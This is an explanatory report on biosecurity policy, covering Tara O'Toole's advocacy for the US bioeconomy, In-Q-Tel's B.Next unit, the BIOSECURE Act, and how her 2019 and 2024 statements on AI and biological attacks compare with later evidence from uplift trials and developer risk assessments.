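She also asked Congress to provide all the science funding promised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Her requests did not include a coordinating office, but the act already calls for one, with full-time staff to support a national programme in engineering biology, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Coordinating the U.S. Government Approach to the Bioeconomy*. O'Toole complained that three administrations had endorsed the bioeconomy without saying clearly what the country needed biotechnology to achieve.

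### B.Next and In-Q-Tel's interest

B.Next, the In-Q-Tel unit that O'Toole led from 2014, started with a narrower purpose. *IQT Lab B.Next and the National Security Implications* describes it as a project to find ways to "rapidly detect and quench epidemics", whether natural or deliberate. During the COVID-19 pandemic it ran a podcast series on outbreak forecasting. In-Q-Tel says one guest was the head of Metabiota, a portfolio company that modelled the spread of disease and rated the epidemic preparedness of nearly 200 countries. In January 2023 B.Next published a report on how officials could get live information during an outbreak, based on a meeting of government, academic and industry experts.

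The unit's scope has since widened to match O'Toole's argument. In-Q-Tel says in a recruitment notice that B.Next invests "across the entire engineering biology spectrum". Two examples from In-Q-Tel's *IQT Quarterly Recap Fall 2025* (2025) are Antheia, which uses engineered microbes to make pharmaceutical ingredients, and Alta Resource Technologies, which uses proteins to separate critical minerals. Antheia's work could bring some pharmaceutical production back to the United States.

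In-Q-Tel has a stake in the policies O'Toole recommends, because public biofoundries and data would help companies like those it invests in. In-Q-Tel does not announce every investment, so outsiders cannot check the full extent of the overlap. Ginkgo Bioworks paid for the CSIS series in which O'Toole spoke. She explicitly bases her claim that non-medical companies struggle to raise money on In-Q-Tel's experience, and published data would strengthen the claim.

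### The 2025 reports

Two reports in 2025 reached similar conclusions. In January, CNAS (2025) argued in *Biopower* that biotechnology would transform national power, and repeated the $4 trillion estimate. It judged that China already dominated synthetic biology and pharmaceutical supply chains, and would overtake the United States unless the United States adopted bold new policies. Its recommendations included a national strategy, more biomanufacturing and better use of biological data.

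The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to study the subject, published its final report in April. It called for at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years and a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* gives a specific plan for the database idea. The Energy Department would run a "Web of Biological Data", a single entry point to standardised data collections, with security controls and computing power. It would start with data from federally funded research.

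The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the people involved belong to a small policy community and some of their employers would gain from the spending. According to ChinaTalk's *Biotech 201*, the commission's chair at the time of the interview was Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, and its vice chair was Michelle Rozo, an In-Q-Tel vice president. Rozo was still vice chair when the report came out. CNAS had invited O'Toole to speak on panels about the bioeconomy in 2021 and 2023.

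The database plan remains largely unrealised. CNAS (2026) described American biological data in March as "fragmented, underfunded, and insecure".

### Bans, open science and the race with China

The 2024 hearing came the day after a Senate committee voted 11–1 for a version of the BIOSECURE Act, a bill to stop federally funded institutions from contracting with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. The bill named the genomics company BGI and the drug services company WuXi AppTec. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to ‘cut off’ US outbound investment in China biotech firms*, the House committee's leaders also wanted to restrict American investment in Chinese biotechnology. WuXi AppTec denied being a security risk, and China's embassy called claims of genetic data theft groundless.

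O'Toole accepted that restrictions on some Chinese companies or researchers might be "prudent and necessary", but said they would not secure the American bioeconomy. China's scientific progress reflected years of heavy investment as well as theft, and an American ban would neither undo that investment nor build biofoundries in the United States. In 2020 she had made a similar point about government reviews of foreign investment, which she supported as long as they didn't ruin the start-ups they were supposed to protect.

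Congress passed a revised BIOSECURE Act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The law no longer names BGI or WuXi AppTec. It gives the White House budget office until December 2026 to publish a list of companies of concern. It restricts federal agencies from buying from those companies or from contractors that use their products for federal work. Existing contracts get a transition period.

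Some people worry that talk of a race could damage science or safety. NSCEB's *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?* states that "we are in a race to win the biotechnology future". If governments believe that, they have a reason to stop sharing results and to rush safety checks. Two witnesses who appeared beside O'Toole in May 2020 emphasized working with China more than she did. Karen Eggleston of Stanford cited Chinese researchers' prompt release of the coronavirus genome as a benefit of sharing data. Jennifer Bouey of the RAND Corporation wanted the American and Chinese disease control agencies to resume their research partnership.

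At CSIS two weeks earlier, O'Toole had called the competition with China real, but said biomedicine depended on "the open sharing of scientific ideas" and that any coronavirus vaccine had to be "a vaccine for the world". She wanted scientists to keep cooperating on disease and food while governments stayed realistic about China's aims. Her 2024 proposals for international genome projects follow the same approach, although by then she spoke mainly of working with allies.

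Her diagnosis helps make this position coherent. If the United States is weak at turning research into products, keeping basic science secret would not fix that, and the country can publish its discoveries and still compete by being better at using them. This reasoning applies less well to genetic databases, which O'Toole wanted to be both widely useful and secure.

She addresses safety less fully. The 2023 paper, as quoted in The Sociable's *Biorevolution may advance human longevity, but also enable biological attacks* (2023), calls for public involvement in weighing risks and warns that a failure to guard against accidents "could endanger the biotech enterprise". Yet her 2024 recommendations to Congress included no measure to prevent laboratory accidents or the misuse of biotechnology. *Biopower* lists dangers that include new biological weapons and a race for breakthroughs without adequate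 safeguards.

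## Does O'Toole think AI makes biological attacks more likely?

O'Toole probably thinks AI will make biological attacks more likely in the long run. She told senators in 2019 that AI would help put new pathogens within reach of many more people and groups, and she is not known to have withdrawn the warning. But in 2024 she told a House committee that an extreme version of this fear, that AI would let anyone make a "perfect pathogen", was not credible in the near term. She is not known to have estimated the probability of an attack, with or without AI. Most of what she has said about AI concerns its value to biological research.

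### Statements from 2019 to 2023

O'Toole gave the 2019 warning in a single sentence of her written testimony to the Senate Armed Services subcommittee. She wrote that as scientists applied AI to reading, writing and editing DNA, "the deliberate creation of new pathogens will be within reach of many more actors". She did not explain how. A possible explanation, based on her general argument about dual-use technology, is that software that helps scientists predict which genetic changes will work saves them time and failed experiments, whether they want to make a vaccine or a weapon. In her next sentence, she gave a second reason unrelated to AI, the spread of genetic engineering through industry.

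By then she had also widened her view of who might carry out an attack. Her 1999 smallpox scenario assumed that only terrorists with a rogue state's resources could obtain and use the virus. In 2019 she listed "the feasibility of non-state actors wielding bioweapons" among the reasons the United States should invest in biodefense immediately. The two views are compatible, because smallpox virus is extremely hard to obtain and the later warning was about making pathogens. She told the senators that the government needed people who understood AI as well as genomics, and had too few of either.

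In her online talk at CSIS in April 2020, O'Toole said that AI would "fundamentally improve the accuracy and the speed" of the core biotechnologies and make them cheaper. She said this was already happening. Her examples were all beneficial: discovering drugs, deciding which patients to treat first, reading X-rays, tailoring medicine to individuals and designing organisms. Later in the talk, she called engineered biological weapons "certainly feasible".

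Some copies of *In-Q-Tel's Tara O'Toole*, ExecutiveBiz's trade summary of this talk, are wrongly dated 2024. The summary calls her In-Q-Tel's executive vice president, a post she left in August 2021. The wrong date makes it look as though she praised AI in the same year that she played down its dangers to Congress.

She has also described the danger from biotechnology without mentioning AI. "We can now engineer biological weapons," she said in a July 2020 talk quoted by The Sociable. In her February 2023 paper for In-Q-Tel, she warned that people could use the ability to alter living things to covertly attack humans, animals or crops, to assassinate people, or to sabotage industries. None of the passages on weapons that The Sociable quotes mentions AI. She discusses AI in the paper as a research tool, "integral to" working out what genes do from very large collections of data. She therefore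 seems to see AI as accelerating the threat of engineered pathogens, which she would worry about even without it.

In November 2023, O'Toole and Sarah Sewall complained in the Washington Examiner that the capital was "consumed by the promise and perils" of generative AI and risked neglecting biotechnology. They still wanted the country to collect enough biological data for advanced AI to analyse.

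### The exchange with Ritchie Torres

O'Toole's best-known remark on AI and biological weapons came on 7 March 2024, at a hearing about the bioeconomy and competition with China. The transcript is in *Growing Stakes* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). She appeared with Jason Kelly of Ginkgo Bioworks and Charles Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Her written testimony discussed AI only as a way to speed up research. In her opening remarks she cited it as a technology that can suddenly upset the competition between countries, and she later told a committee member that "China is all over AI and bio".

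Near the end, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, asked where society should draw the line on editing human genes. O'Toole thought the line would be very hard to draw. She suggested that a group including ordinary citizens meet soon to work through specific cases. People always raise the ethical questions about biotechnology, she said, "and then we do nothing because it's hard".

Torres said that some pathogens spread easily but kill few people, while others kill many but spread poorly. He could imagine AI and biotechnology together allowing "anyone anywhere" to make a "perfect pathogen" that is both highly lethal and highly transmissible. He asked whether this could be prevented, and how.

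O'Toole replied, "I do not think that is a credible near-term nightmare." She said she was increasingly worried that "doomsday fears of AI and biotechnology" would get in the way of productive uses of both, and that people had to be very careful when speculating about "the bad things that could happen". She agreed that the country needed biosecurity, but wanted it to focus on "what we can do today" instead of every speculative future.

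Kelly added that AI models trained on DNA had not yet had their "ChatGPT moment", and that the biggest risk to the United States was that it would happen somewhere else first. He expected threats to come from many places, as they do in computing, and wanted constant monitoring for viruses. Earlier in the hearing, he had told another member that AI was helping to spread biotechnology to more people, and that this gave the United States and China a shared interest in stopping non-state actors from making viral weapons. O'Toole had given a similar warning in 2019, but nobody asked her about it.

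*It's time to get real about U.S. biocompetitiveness*, a commentary in the trade publication BioCentury, interpreted her answer as an attempt to reassure Torres and other policymakers that such concerns were misplaced, and to steer the conversation back to strengthening American biotechnology. It is right about where she wanted the discussion to go, but "misplaced" is stronger than her own words, which the commentary quotes. She said only that the nightmare was not credible in the "near-term", and she accepted the need for biosecurity in the same answer. The commentary's reading also supported its argument that Congress was preparing to "slay imaginary dragons" while ignoring the industry's real problems.

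O'Toole's answer to Torres is her latest known public statement on AI and biological weapons, though she may have said more since. Her 2019 warning is about people misusing AI. She doesn't discuss AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the possibility that people will lose control of AI in any known statement.

### Do the 2019 and 2024 statements conflict?

| | November 2019 | March 2024 |
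|---|---|---|
| Subject of the hearing | Biological threats and the Defense Department | The bioeconomy and China |
| Who could do it | "Many more actors" than before | Anyone, anywhere |
| What they could make | New pathogens | A pathogen both highly lethal and highly transmissible |
| When | As AI and bioengineering advance, with no date | In the near term |
| O'Toole's view | It will happen | Not credible |

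Taken literally, the statements are compatible. Someone can expect the number of groups able to make a dangerous new pathogen to rise from a hypothetical 20 to 200 and still think it far-fetched that anyone will soon be able to make the worst one imaginable.

People who study the subject often distinguish between two effects of AI. In a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants stressed that general-purpose chatbots can give more people biological knowledge and help with problems. Others were more concerned about specialised design tools, which may increase what experts can do. O'Toole's 2019 sentence is mainly about the first effect. Torres's nightmare would require both effects to be very strong, because in it an amateur gets a weapon that no expert is known to have made.

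O'Toole gave Torres no reasons for her answer. Her best argument would probably have been that it is hard to turn a design on a computer into a living organism that behaves as intended. Even the signatories of NTI's July 2025 *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, who were much more worried than she was, wrote that building viruses from AI designs was "not trivial", although they thought it was getting easier.

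O'Toole's warning to Congress against speculating about bad things that could happen still differs in attitude from her remarks at CSIS in 2020, when she urged the country not to suffer another "failure of imagination". It is also a little odd coming from a designer of Dark Winter, which asked former officials to imagine a catastrophe. In her defence, Dark Winter was about a virus that exists, and it pointed to something the government could do, which was buy vaccine. Torres's scenario had no such obvious remedy.

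O'Toole also did not say how many years she meant by "near-term". For policy, it matters whether the danger will arrive before the defences are ready. If a defence takes ten years to build and the threat is eight years away, the work is already late, even though few people would call the threat near-term. O'Toole made much the same case in 2019, when she asked for immediate investment against threats that she expected to grow. Her answer to Torres mentioned neither that timetable nor the more modest danger she had described to the senators, so anyone who heard only the 2024 answer could easily have concluded that she was relaxed about AI and biology in general.

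The most likely explanation is that the 2019 hearing was about threats, while the 2024 hearing was about industry and China. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat opened the 2024 hearing by talking about enhanced soldiers, and the Democrat also talked about mind-reading software. Her complaint in the Washington Examiner four months earlier suggests that she already thought talk about AI was drawing attention away from biotechnology. Her job at In-Q-Tel, which invests in biotechnology companies that heavy regulation could hurt, is a less convincing explanation because she worked there in 2019 too. She may also have become less worried, and her public statements are too few to rule that out.

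### Evidence since 2024

The most direct test of whether AI turns amateurs into capable biologists is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

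This result supports O'Toole's answer to Torres, because nearly all the novices failed, with or without AI, at work much easier than inventing a perfect pathogen. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Pooling results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success somewhat less likely) to 2.62 (AI helps a lot). Today's models are also much more capable than those of mid-2025. The trial has little bearing on the 2019 warning, because the "many more actors" O'Toole had in mind could include people who already have some training.

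AI has appeared to help more with planning than with laboratory work. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a trial that Anthropic published in May 2025, in which people using its Claude Opus 4 model did 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work. The gap between the two results fits the idea that practical skill is still a barrier, although the trials differed in too many ways to prove it. The essay also reports that in April 2025, 13 months after O'Toole's answer to Torres, OpenAI concluded that its models were approaching "high risk", the level at which they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism.

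Anthropic has since gone further. It has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known types of weapon and a higher one for help with novel ones. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), its safety report on that model, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. This is evidence that a leading developer takes seriously the possibility that its product could help more people make a weapon, which is broadly what O'Toole warned about in 2019. It is not evidence for Torres's scenario, since a perfect pathogen would be a novel weapon and so fall under the higher threshold. The company's judgement about its own product may also be cautious or mistaken, and it doesn't show how many users want to do harm or would succeed.

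The 2019 sentence was about new pathogens, and the evidence on those has moved towards O'Toole's warning. Guerra (2026), a former White House science official, reports in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have used AI to help produce viruses that do not exist in nature. Guerra thinks there is still time to build several layers of defence before AI's usefulness for weapons is beyond doubt. The scientists' work does not show that people without their training and equipment could do the same, or that the viruses would be dangerous to humans.

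The likelihood of attacks depends on intent as well as ability. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. These cases show that some people want such help, but hiding a location doesn't prove hostile intent, and asking for help is far from carrying out an attack. The historical record is mildly reassuring, because the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) finds that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 terrorists experimented only with crude unconventional weapons that killed few people. But its subtitle raises "the Possibility of a Dystopian Future", and a record from before capable AI is a weaker guide to future attacks.

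Many of O'Toole's peers now sound more worried than she did in 2024. More than 40 people, including her former deputy, Thomas Inglesby, have signed a statement from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. They warned that AI could help people design pathogens worse than any in nature, and that this "could be feasible within the next few years" without adequate safeguards. O'Toole was not listed as a signatory in July 2026, but she may not have been asked.

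The signatories disagree with O'Toole less than it first appears, and mostly about timing. Their most damaging scenario involves "a sophisticated malicious actor", not anyone anywhere, so they do not endorse the nightmare Torres described. If "the next few years" counts as near-term, they consider credible a danger somewhat smaller than the one O'Toole dismissed and close to the one she had warned about in 2019.

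In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately run panel of former officials and politicians, added AI to its 2021 list of 15 technologies that the United States should develop to defend itself against biological threats. The addition shows how important AI has become to people who advise on biodefense, but it is a recommendation about where to put money and effort and does not measure how much AI would help an attacker. It is consistent with both positions O'Toole has taken, in 2019 that the government should prepare for AI's effect on biological threats and in 2024 that the country should make productive use of AI.
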